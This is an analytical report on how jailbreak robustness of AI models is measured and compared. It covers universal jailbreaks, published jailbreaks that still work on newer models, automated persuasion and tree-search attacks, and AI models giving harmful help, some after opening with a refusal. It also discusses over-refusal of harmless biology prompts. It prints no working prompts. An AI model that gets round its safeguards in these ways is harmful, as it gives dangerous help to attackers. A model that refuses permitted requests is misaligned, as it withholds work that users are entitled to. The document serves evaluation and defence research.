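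SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark has 542 biology prompts, written by experts and sorted by risk. It scores models separately on refusing hazardous prompts and answering harmless ones. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests on models from ten developers. Most scores stayed flat between 6 October and 5 November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless prompts to 57%. A composite index would have shown this change as an improvement in safety, and readers couldn't have told whether the model had become better at refusing or more willing to help.

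### How one system can look both strong and weak

Success rates and costs can lead to opposite conclusions, as two hypothetical systems show. A tester has 100 harmful requests and 1,000 different attacks, and each attempt costs 5 cents.

On system A, every attack works on three of the 100 requests, an average success rate of 3%, and the successes are spread evenly across the requests. Someone who wants the answer to one particular request needs only about 33 attempts, costing less than $2. The system still looks very strong by FAR.AI's measure because there is no universal jailbreak.

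On system B, 999 attacks never work and one works on 90 requests. The average success rate is 0.09%, about a thirty-third of A's. Yet an attacker could try all 1,000 attacks on eight requests each for $400 and would almost certainly find the one that works. After that, getting an answer to nearly any request in the domain would cost a few cents, and anyone the attacker shared the attack with could skip the search.

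B is worse if the main danger is a long project such as building a weapon, and A is worse if a single answer does serious harm. We therefore can't tell which system is safer from the success rate or the cost without assuming what kind of attacker it faces.

| Measure | Who reports it | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a universal jailbreak | Timm and colleagues | Many attacks that each work on a few requests |
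| Success rate for single prompts | Conley and Chang | A much higher rate in conversations |
| Success rate per attempt | Gray Swan | A rare attack that almost always works |
| Compliance with direct requests | Struppek and colleagues | Near-total failure under a known attack |
| Resilience gap | MLCommons | Harmful answers to plain requests |
| Composite index | Artificial Analysis | Weak refusals offset by helpfulness |

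### The attacker's skill and budget

The FAR.AI test shows the effect of skill unusually clearly because the expert and the random search used the same building blocks. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert relied on blocks that usually work and left out the rest.

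The expert's skill made existing weaknesses easier to exploit but didn't reveal new ones. When the ten pairings of these two models with five domains were ranked by success rate, the two searches put them in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93). On Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither search found a universal jailbreak. However, there was only one expert, who had to spread the 500 combinations evenly over 23 basic strategies and didn't tailor them to any model. An expert free to concentrate on the most promising approach might have done better.

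FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, because running them across so many combinations would have cost too much. It acknowledges that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended systems. Zhu and colleagues used an automated attack of this kind to get past Anthropic's classifiers in tests of earlier Claude models. FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks on Fable 5 doesn't contradict that result, because the two tests involved different models and different types of attacker.

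Public competitions bring in far more people. In Gray Swan's competition, held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to anonymised models and succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at all, with an average of 133 successes each. The 2.8% is therefore too high for the typical participant, who never succeeded, and too low for the skilled ones as a group, who presumably reused whatever worked. By model, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

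A developer worried about casual misuse might care most about the three quarters of participants who failed. For catastrophic misuse, the best few participants matter more, and an average across all participants tends to understate what those few can do. AISI addresses this by measuring how many hours its experts need to jailbreak a model.

### Harm domains, layers and dates

The same system can be well defended in one domain and barely defended in another. FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 would cost its one-at-a-time attacker $102 in chemistry, $136 for radiological and nuclear threats and $164 for explosives. In biology, the estimate was over $14,200, the same as for Fable 5. An update can also improve defenses in only one domain. The expert search found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in each of the other domains it found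 about as many or more for Grok 4.5.

Cisco's tests covered other topics, including hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. A model that swears may still refuse to help with a nerve agent, so a high attack success rate in such a test needn't mean weak protection against requests about weapons. Within Cisco's tests, attacks across all 15 models succeeded 61% of the time on requests about murder but only 4% of the time on bomb threats. Both figures are rough because each rests on at most 75 attempts.

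Results also depend on the type of task. Most of these tests score written answers, but a model can also act as an agent that runs commands and attacks a network. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and AISI jointly evaluated Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in a report published by the US standards agency NIST. They found that its safeguards allowed it to work on developing exploits as an agent, but that it was much less capable than the best models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5. A jailbreak success rate doesn't measure capability, so a stronger model can be more dangerous at the same rate.

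Results also depend on which layers of the system the researchers attacked. FAR.AI sent its July attacks to the companies' own APIs, with whatever safeguards the companies ran there. Conley and Chang write that their study measures the base models and doesn't describe products with system prompts and content filters. Chang told Help Net Security that guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it" (*Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*). This is probably true, but Chang's company sells guardrails and has a reason to emphasise it, and the study doesn't measure how much they help. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly in OpenAI's tests without production safeguards but held up in FAR.AI's tests with them, which suggests that the safeguards can have a large effect.

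For the Safety Index, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own endpoints but runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. This setup fairly represents what a motivated attacker faces, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave the classifiers out. It is a poor guide for a business that plans to offer an open model behind its own filters. An open model could also rank below a closed one despite better refusal training.

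Finally, researchers ran these tests at different times. FAR.AI attacked Fable 5 in the week of 13 July 2026, before Anthropic loosened the model's biology classifier in August. FAR.AI's biology result therefore applies to a much stricter system than the one users had from August onwards. Finding out whether the newer system resists the same attacks would require repeating the test.

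## Do published jailbreaks keep working?

Some published jailbreaks keep working, and whether one does depends mostly on who built the model. A jailbreak posted months ago may still work word for word on a model with little protection beyond refusal training. On the best-defended models, old prompts almost always fail, but skilled attackers have often found new ones that work. Few studies follow a jailbreak or a system over time, and even fewer test the same system before and after a fix.

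### Replaying old jailbreaks

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every plain request for help with cyber attacks, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. The testers then tried a jailbreak that someone had written for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. It worked on every request without any changes.

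This took FAR.AI about 15 minutes. It also spent 45 minutes on a second attack and two and a half hours on a third, but both worked on 99.6% of requests, so the extra time didn't improve the results. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. FAR.AI gives no success rate for the old jailbreak on V3.2, but this hardly matters, because a model that fails every time can't be more resistant than its predecessor.

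Open weights don't explain why the jailbreak worked on DeepSeek's hosted service. The researchers attacked the model through DeepSeek's own API, where the company could have added a classifier that recognised the published text. Struppek and colleagues stress that developers can't patch open weights once people have downloaded them, so those copies will stay vulnerable to this jailbreak permanently.

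Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025) reported a similar finding a year earlier in *Dark LLMs*, a paper from Ben-Gurion University. They tested a jailbreak that had been on Reddit for more than seven months and found that many of the leading models they tried, including commercial ones, were still vulnerable to it. They then built a broader version, which worked on nearly all the models. The paper doesn't name the models or give success rates, so nobody can check how their successors compare, and the finding is now mainly of historical interest.

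When Fire and colleagues reported the problem, several companies didn't reply, and others said it fell outside their bug bounties. At least two large developers now handle such reports differently. Anthropic takes jailbreak reports through HackerOne, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a routine of reproducing each reported jailbreak, fixing the weakness and testing again. The DeepSeek result suggests that not every developer has adopted this practice.

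Old prompts do much worse against recent Claude models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, Nicola Franco put each of 7,826 harmful requests into six fixed templates of familiar types, including encoded text and role-play. This made almost 47,000 attempts per model. Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmful help in 80 of them (0.17%) and Fable 5 in 17 (0.04%).

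The contrast between DeepSeek and Claude is probably real, but these studies may exaggerate it. Researchers are more likely to publish a result when a public jailbreak still works than when it fails, because it makes a better story. FAR.AI doesn't say whether it also tried public jailbreaks that failed on V4-Pro. Franco's templates are generic, and a prompt that a skilled person had tuned to Claude would be a harder test. A fairer comparison would replay the same dated collection of public jailbreaks on every developer's current system and report all the jailbreaks that failed.

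### New versions of known techniques

A developer can block a published prompt and still leave a model vulnerable to a new combination of the same techniques. In a 2026 test, researchers tried one combination of known techniques on 23 models from seven providers. It had a high success rate on nine models but never fully succeeded on recent Anthropic models or Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Similarly, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up against recombined jailbreaks, but two competitors did not.

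A developer whose models have resisted jailbreaks may still release a less resistant one. Besides the fixed templates, Franco ran two automated attacks on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. In the persuasion attack, an attacker model rewrites each request once to give the target a reason to help, without access to the reply. In the tree search, the attacker model writes several versions of the request and uses the target's replies to develop the most promising versions over up to three rounds. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, rated it harmful.

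| Attack success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion and tree search together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Fable 5 was clearly harder to jailbreak than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 was easier to jailbreak than either. One of the two attacks worked far better on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. Both attack methods had been public for about two years, since researchers presented them at conferences in 2024. A replay test would still have missed every prompt, because the attacker model wrote new ones.

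Part of Fable 5's advantage came from its many empty replies, which still count as failures for a user seeking harmful help. Among attempts that got a non-empty reply, the tree search succeeded at fairly similar rates of 10.1% on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. Persuasion rates still differed sharply, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% respectively. Franco concludes that Fable 5.1 really is easier to persuade, but that most of the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 under tree search reflects how often each gave a non-empty reply.

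Fable 5 had a lower jailbreak success rate than Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 whether Franco required one judge or all five to find an answer harmful. The order of the other two depended on how many judges had to agree. With one judge enough, the rate was 10.4% for Opus 4.8 and 9.9% for Fable 5.1, but with all five required it was 1.4% and 4.1%. One judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found only 20% of the flagged answers harmful, while the other four found between 58% and 67% harmful, so the four-judge rule often required all the others to agree.

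The comparison's main weakness is still that the attacker model changed between the two rounds. Franco argues that this can't explain the whole difference, because a stronger attacker should have raised the success of both methods by about the same factor. Success actually rose about 18-fold for persuasion and by about three quarters for tree search. However, a stronger attacker could help persuasion more, because a persuasion attack gets one try and so depends heavily on how well the attacker writes, whereas a search can recover from a poor first draft. The tree search also lost its separate scoring model in the second round and relied on the attacker's own scores, which may have lowered its success rate.

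The kinds of requests that succeeded also changed from model to model. Across the two attacks, Opus 4.8 helped with 21.9% of requests to develop exploits, and neither Fable model helped with any. Under tree search, the success rate on child-safety requests fell from 18.6% on Opus 4.8 to 10.2% on Fable 5 and 5.5% on Fable 5.1. But Fable 5.1 gave harmful help in 45.6% of attempts involving psychological manipulation, the highest rate for any of the 55 types of request. Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. Testing only cybersecurity and child safety would have shown progress from model to model, apart from a slight rise in the success rate on cybersecurity requests from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

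Franco also read a random sample of answers from Fable 5.1 that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth began with a refusal or a warning but then gave the requested content, for example as a list of manipulation tactics to "recognise". A tester who read only the first lines would have counted these as refusals. Franco hasn't had people check the answers on a large scale, so the exact percentages depend on the AI judges' verdicts.

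OpenAI's models haven't improved steadily either. In tests without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra did better, even though OpenAI had kept the test's attackers out of its training. The GPT-6.2 models then did worse before OpenAI adjusted them.

### Refusals that change without a jailbreak

A model may also become more or less willing to answer harmful requests sent without a jailbreak. In February 2026, Kowal and colleagues repeated FAR.AI's tests of whether models would try to persuade people on extreme topics such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. The GPT and Claude models had improved and complied with almost none of the requests. Google's models had worsened, and Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused.

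Google has since released Gemini 4, so this result doesn't describe its current models. But it shows that different developers' models can change in opposite directions over the same period. An old jailbreak may therefore seem to work on a new model only because the model has stopped refusing plain requests. That can't be the explanation for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which refused every plain request.

OpenAI publishes a longer series of test results for biology. It tested four successive models, without their outer safeguards, on the same prompts, which came from red-teaming, real traffic and synthetic data.

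| Model | Safe response, severe prompts | Safe response, dual-use prompts | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 on harmful prompts, but it also refused 30% of harmless ones, up from 15%. The next two models almost eliminated these unnecessary refusals but were a little less safe, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. Whether that tradeoff was worthwhile depends on how well the outer safeguards catch what the model lets through. The first column shows only the decline in safety after GPT-5.4, but the main change was that the model became much more useful to biologists.

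### How long it takes to find a new jailbreak

The best-known evidence of progress comes from AISI, which measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. Finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on the first system and more than seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

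However, the two times measure different tasks. The expert broke the first system in 10 minutes by finding and applying an attack that was already public, but had to invent a new attack for the second. If the first developer had fixed that one public weakness, the expert would have had to invent an attack there too, which might have taken an hour or a day. The 40-fold increase therefore combines two improvements, the fixing of a known weakness and greater resistance to new attacks, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

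The comparison also covers only two systems, which AISI doesn't name. Xander Davies, whose team at AISI does this work, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). He also says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. If the team became more skilled during those six months, the increase in attack time would understate how much the defences improved.

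Davies attributes the progress to developers' investment in measures such as separate classifiers and training for robustness. AISI also checked whether more intelligent models are simply better at recognising jailbreaks, and found only a weak relationship. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI adds that a more capable model can even be easier to attack, for example if it understands an encoding that the weaker model monitoring it doesn't. The competition tested agents and included many kinds of request, so it isn't direct evidence about biology. But it gives developers little reason to expect that greater intelligence alone will remove old weaknesses.

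The gains were also limited to certain subjects and companies. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours for a biology jailbreak but only about 10 minutes for other harmful content. Among the latest models from different providers at the time, the same kind of jailbreak took 30 minutes on some and five hours on others. Safeguards for open-weight models improved much more slowly, because an attacker can remove the refusal training and switch off any classifiers.

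Judging by results from 2026, known failures seem to last longest where developers have added few defences beyond refusal training, either for the whole model or for a particular subject. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed a replay test in every domain. Franco's highest success rates on Fable 5.1 were for manipulation, white-collar crime, violent content and insults, which Anthropic's specialised cyber and biology classifiers don't cover. Even a strong developer may choose to protect some of these subjects less, since a lesson on manipulation does less damage than a working exploit and has more legitimate uses.

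AISI has also kept searching on newer systems, but none of its red-team posts up to 23 November 2026 has a title indicating an update to the biology comparison. The newer results with published times are about cybersecurity.

| System | Domain | What AISI's experts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of the two leading systems | Biology | 10 minutes, with a public attack |
| System released six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours, with a new attack |
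| GPT-5.5 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 | Cybersecurity | Often a few hours, in each of several rounds |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from The Decoder, a technology news site. It reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had identified for the test, including tasks where the model acted as an agent over several steps.

These four results don't form a trend, because the domains differ and the experts testing GPT-5.6 had information that no customer gets. OpenAI let them see the exact wording of its policies, its safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts on each attempt as they made it. An attacker who can see why an attempt failed needs far fewer attempts. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol without this access, so the system's weaknesses were probably hard to find from outside but not rare.

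Hours of expert time may also become less useful as a measure. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program does the searching, an expert might spend an hour setting it up while the program makes many thousands of attempts. A comparison with the older seven-hour figure would then have to include the cost of those attempts and the chance that the developer notices them and bans the account.

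### Testing one system before and after a fix

Most of these comparisons can't isolate the effect of a fix because they involve different models. DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4-Pro, like Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, differ in much more than their response to one jailbreak. Few published tests keep the model the same and change only the safeguards.

One of them appears in OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6. Before release, the company spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. It then measured how well the best one worked on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. The steps separate the effect of the jailbreak on the model from the effect of the safeguards:

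| GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, original safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after further mitigations | 0% |

The first two rows show that the model kept almost all of its ability under the jailbreak. The original safeguards cut completed tasks from 83.0% to 10.0%, and the new mitigations stopped the rest. This is unusually informative for a developer's test because it measures whether the attacker could finish a task, while most tests measure only whether the model agreed to help. But OpenAI already had the attack when it designed the mitigations, so the last row is the result of replaying a known attack. Anthropic's report that one technique now fails on Fable 5 in over 99% of cases is the same kind of evidence.

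AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds. After each round, it reported the jailbreaks it found, OpenAI improved the system, and AISI attacked it again. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round up to the July launch. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without reducing its abilities. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate each jailbreak AISI had reported, but AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones.

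On one system, the success rate of replayed jailbreaks fell to zero within a few weeks, while new searches kept finding jailbreaks that worked. The mitigations blocked the jailbreaks OpenAI knew about, which matters because most would-be attackers copy what others have found. The repeated searches show that experts with inside information could replace a lost jailbreak in hours. OpenAI doesn't give the time for each round, so it's unclear whether replacements were getting harder to find. If AISI had needed two hours in the first round and nine in the last, the fixes would have been making progress even though every round ended in a jailbreak.

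After AISI found its six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but according to The Decoder, AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. There is therefore no independent public result showing whether the updates stopped the jailbreak.

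## What does one successful jailbreak show?

Most people hear about a jailbreak through a single example, often a screenshot on social media. If verified, the example proves that the model can give harmful help, but not that its failures are frequent or broad. Failures are frequent if a substantial share of a specified set of jailbreak attempts succeed. They are broad if one reusable method works on most harmful requests in a domain, as a universal jailbreak does.

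Tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in summer 2026 show that one of these claims can be true of a model when another is not. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models on the same benchmark refuse over 90%. Failures were therefore frequent by SecureBio's standard, although OpenAI may have meant to allow some of those answers. Yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in biology or any other domain, while AISI found universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity before the launch. A screenshot of the model answering one dangerous biology question could not have revealed any of these results.

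A claim about frequency also has to specify which attempts it covers. OpenAI tested the monitoring system for its GPT-5.6 models on a deliberately difficult set of conversations, and the system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. It missed about one in five cybersecurity cases in that set, but it could miss a much smaller share of crude attacks and a much larger share of skilled ones.

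### Why even a strong system produces screenshots

Suppose 1,000 people each make 50 attempts to jailbreak a system, and each attempt has an independent one in 10,000 chance of success. Across all 50,000 attempts, we would expect about five successes, and the chance of at least one is 99.3%. Someone will almost certainly be able to post a screenshot of a successful jailbreak, even though the system resists 99.99% of attempts.

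Now compare a system that is 100 times easier to jailbreak:

| Invented example | Strong system | Weak system |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | 0.01% | 1% |
| Expected successes in 50,000 attempts | 5 | 500 |
| Chance that at least one of 1,000 people succeeds | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| Chance that one particular person succeeds in 50 attempts | 0.5% | 39.5% |

A strong system is almost as likely as a weak one to produce a screenshot of a successful jailbreak, so the screenshot barely helps to tell them apart. If a reader starts out thinking the system is equally likely to be strong or weak, the screenshot raises the probability that it is weak from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.993), or 50.2%.

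The same screenshot would be much stronger evidence if one tester had announced 50 attempts in advance and promised to publish the result either way. A success would then be about 79 times as likely on the weak system, and the reader should raise the probability that the system is weak from 50% to almost 99%. The evidence would be stronger because the reader would know how many attempts there were and that the tester would also have reported a failure.

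Real attempts vary more than this. Biroli found with small open models that some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others, so the crowd's five successes might all involve the same few requests. People also copy methods that work. But the basic problem remains at realistic success rates. In Gray Swan's November competition, the most resistant model failed in about 0.3% of attempts, which would give the imaginary crowd about 150 successes.

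Success by experts can be just as uninformative. Davies reported in December 2025 that AISI had jailbroken every system it tested. If experts always succeed eventually, a success against one system doesn't show whether it is better or worse than another. Systems can instead be compared by how long the experts needed, which ranged from minutes to hours.

Selection can also hide serious failures. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that participants in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bug bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks must sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. A participant who gets a model to help with a biological weapon therefore needs permission to post the jailbreak, although no permission is needed to post one that only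 makes a model swear. Anthropic's newer reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. Public examples may therefore make a model's cyber safeguards look weaker than its biology safeguards simply because researchers are freer to discuss cyber jailbreaks.

### What turns an example into evidence

Someone who has found a jailbreak can make the finding much more informative by adding the following:

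- A fixed prompt. The finder stops editing the jailbreak before the test. Otherwise, each success might depend on a prompt tailored to that request.
- Fresh requests. Someone else chooses harmful requests from across the domain that the finder did not use while developing the jailbreak.
- A count of attempts. This includes the failures and the other jailbreaks the finder tried first.
- Independent replication. Another team gets the same result from an ordinary account, which makes a forgery or an unusual account setting unlikely.
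- Expert grading. Someone who knows the subject checks that the answers are correct and useful as well as alarming.
- A comparison. The tester sends the same requests to the system without the jailbreak, and to other models with it. The results show how much the jailbreak adds and whether the weakness is specific to one developer.

Replication and expert grading establish that the failure was real. Claiming how often the jailbreak works requires knowing the number of attempts, and claiming how broadly it works depends most on testing the same jailbreak prompt with new requests.

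A small test can show whether a jailbreak works across many requests. Suppose a fixed jailbreak gets harmful help on 38 of 40 fresh requests, with one attempt at each. That is a 95% success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 83.5% to 98.6% by Wilson's method. The lower limit is above the 75% threshold that FAR.AI uses for a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak with a true success rate of 75% would succeed on 38 or more of 40 requests in only about one in 1,000 tests.

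That last figure matters if the finder tested many jailbreaks and reported the best. Out of 1,000 jailbreaks that each work on 75% of requests, about one would succeed on 38 or more of 40 by luck, and its 95% score would overstate its true rate of 75%. Testing the winner on another 40 requests would give a fairer estimate. But luck could hardly make a much narrower jailbreak score this well. A jailbreak that works on half of all requests has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding on at least 38 of 40, so even the best of 1,000 such jailbreaks would almost never do it. A test on 40 new requests can therefore be better evidence of how broadly a jailbreak works than hundreds of screenshots of successes the finder picked.

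This reasoning assumes that the 40 requests are varied. If they all ask for slightly different versions of one piece of malware, they show only that the jailbreak works for that kind of malware.

The Decoder reports that AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, which makes it a real example of a broad jailbreak. OpenAI chose the requests, so AISI can't have reported only the ones that worked. But AISI may have used the same requests to develop the jailbreak, in which case the test did not use new ones.

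### Why one working method may be enough

Critics of this statistical caution can reply that attackers don't choose their methods at random. They look for one that works and then use it every time, so a low average success rate isn't very reassuring once such a method is known. Davies contrasts a model that once said something toxic with "a recipe you can use to consistently get out harmful, accurate information".

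A working jailbreak can also spread to people who could never have found it themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosives and plan attacks. One skilled member of such a group can supply jailbreaks to everyone else, which surveys of how often ordinary users succeed would not detect.

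Attackers can also choose which model to use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so security depends heavily on the least protected advanced model they can access. A universal jailbreak for one sufficiently capable model may therefore be enough for an attacker, even if it fails on every other model.

A jailbreak's breadth matters most for long tasks. OpenAI expects meaningful help with a cyber attack to take dozens to hundreds of conversation turns, and argues that the effort required would rise exponentially if the attacker needed a new jailbreak at every turn.

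The attacker's effort rises exponentially with the number of steps if a refusal forces a restart, but not if the attacker can retry the failed step. Suppose a hypothetical attack has 50 steps and a jailbreak works on each step 90% of the time. If one refusal ends the whole project, for instance because the developer bans the account, the attacker completes all 50 steps only 0.5% of the time and needs almost 200 runs on average. If the attacker can retry failed steps, the project takes about 56 attempts on average. In that case, a jailbreak with a 90% success rate is nearly as useful as a perfect one, and account bans may do more to stop the attacker than a slightly higher refusal rate would. If each step instead needed its own narrow jailbreak that took three hours to develop, the project would require 150 hours of preparation.

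These arguments are sound, and they mean a replicated universal jailbreak is serious whatever the average success rate. They don't make an isolated screenshot more informative, because it may show an answer that nobody could obtain again. Once other people have shown that a jailbreak works on demand, its danger no longer depends on how many attempts failed before it was found. That number still helps estimate how soon someone else will find a similar one.

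### Claims that outsiders cannot check

In July 2026, the pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a "universal" jailbreak but withheld it. Withholding a powerful jailbreak can be responsible, since publishing it would help attackers. But outsiders then can't tell whether "universal" means that the method works on most requests in a domain, on several companies' models, or only on everything its finder happened to try. Without the prompt, they also can't test it on new requests, count the failures or find out whether an update has stopped it, so they have little basis for accepting or dismissing such a claim.

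Private reports can leave the public knowing just as little. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak. His report included screenshots and redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. xAI could have tested the claim on its own model, but according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it sent only an automated response. The public can't tell from this whether the jailbreak was as broad as Barton-Cooper believed, or whether xAI fixed it.

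When developers do respond, they usually grade the severity of a jailbreak themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a company that advertises how well its models withstand outside testing has a reason to play down a serious finding. People who report jailbreaks have the opposite incentive, because a "universal" jailbreak brings them more attention than a narrow one.

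An independent evaluator could settle much of this without publishing the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a body that would receive reports, grade them against a common standard and coordinate fixes with all the affected companies. Such a body could run an unpublished jailbreak prompt on 40 requests of its own and publish only the score, the system tested and the date. Readers would then know how broadly the jailbreak worked, and attackers would learn little more than that it exists.

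### What it means when testers find nothing

It is equally easy to read too much into a clean result. Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. As with FAR.AI's 1,000 random candidates, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, which here is 1%. (At a true rate of 1%, the chance of 300 straight failures is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%.)

A 1% failure rate is high for a service with many users, because a million similar attempts would produce about 10,000 successful jailbreaks. The strong system in the invented example, which fails once in 10,000 attempts, would get through 300 attempts without a failure 97% of the time. With many users, it would still fail often enough to produce many screenshots of successful jailbreaks. To show that a system was at least that strong, a tester would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure.

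More attempts of the same kind can lower this limit, but the limit applies only to attacks like those the tester tried. A tester who sends 30,000 slightly different role-play prompts learns very little about an attack that spreads a task over several conversations. Researchers have tried to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test, and have tested defences against attackers who adapt to them.

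### Forecasting rare failures

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used small tests to predict what would happen with far more prompts. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, started from the fact that a model's answers vary. A prompt that the model refuses in every test may still have a small chance of producing harmful help. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. If the prompts have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

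1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

This extends the formula for repeated attempts to cover prompts with different chances of success. Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts most likely to succeed, and a small test will probably miss the worst prompts users eventually send.

The method estimates those missing prompts from the most dangerous ones in the test. It converts each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall roughly linearly as that score increases. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the score that only one prompt in 10,000, or one in 100,000, would exceed.

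In an invented example, a tester sends 1,000 jailbreak prompts and gets no harmful answers. The tenth most dangerous prompt has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), which is what one would expect of the worst prompt among 100. The most dangerous has a probability of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), which is what one would expect of the worst among 1,000. Under the straight-line assumption, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds (from −6 to −4).

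| Number of prompts | Probability for the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶, or one in a million |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7% |

The tester saw no failures but can forecast that 100,000 similar prompts would include one that works about once in 60 tries. An attacker who found that prompt could keep sending it until it worked.

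Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, another model wrote 100,000 prompts asking for instructions. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the probability that the worst of up to 90,000 others would succeed. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten.

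Even so, this was better than fitting a curve to all the prompts, a simpler method whose average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. The simpler method also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new one. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release a model that will fail.

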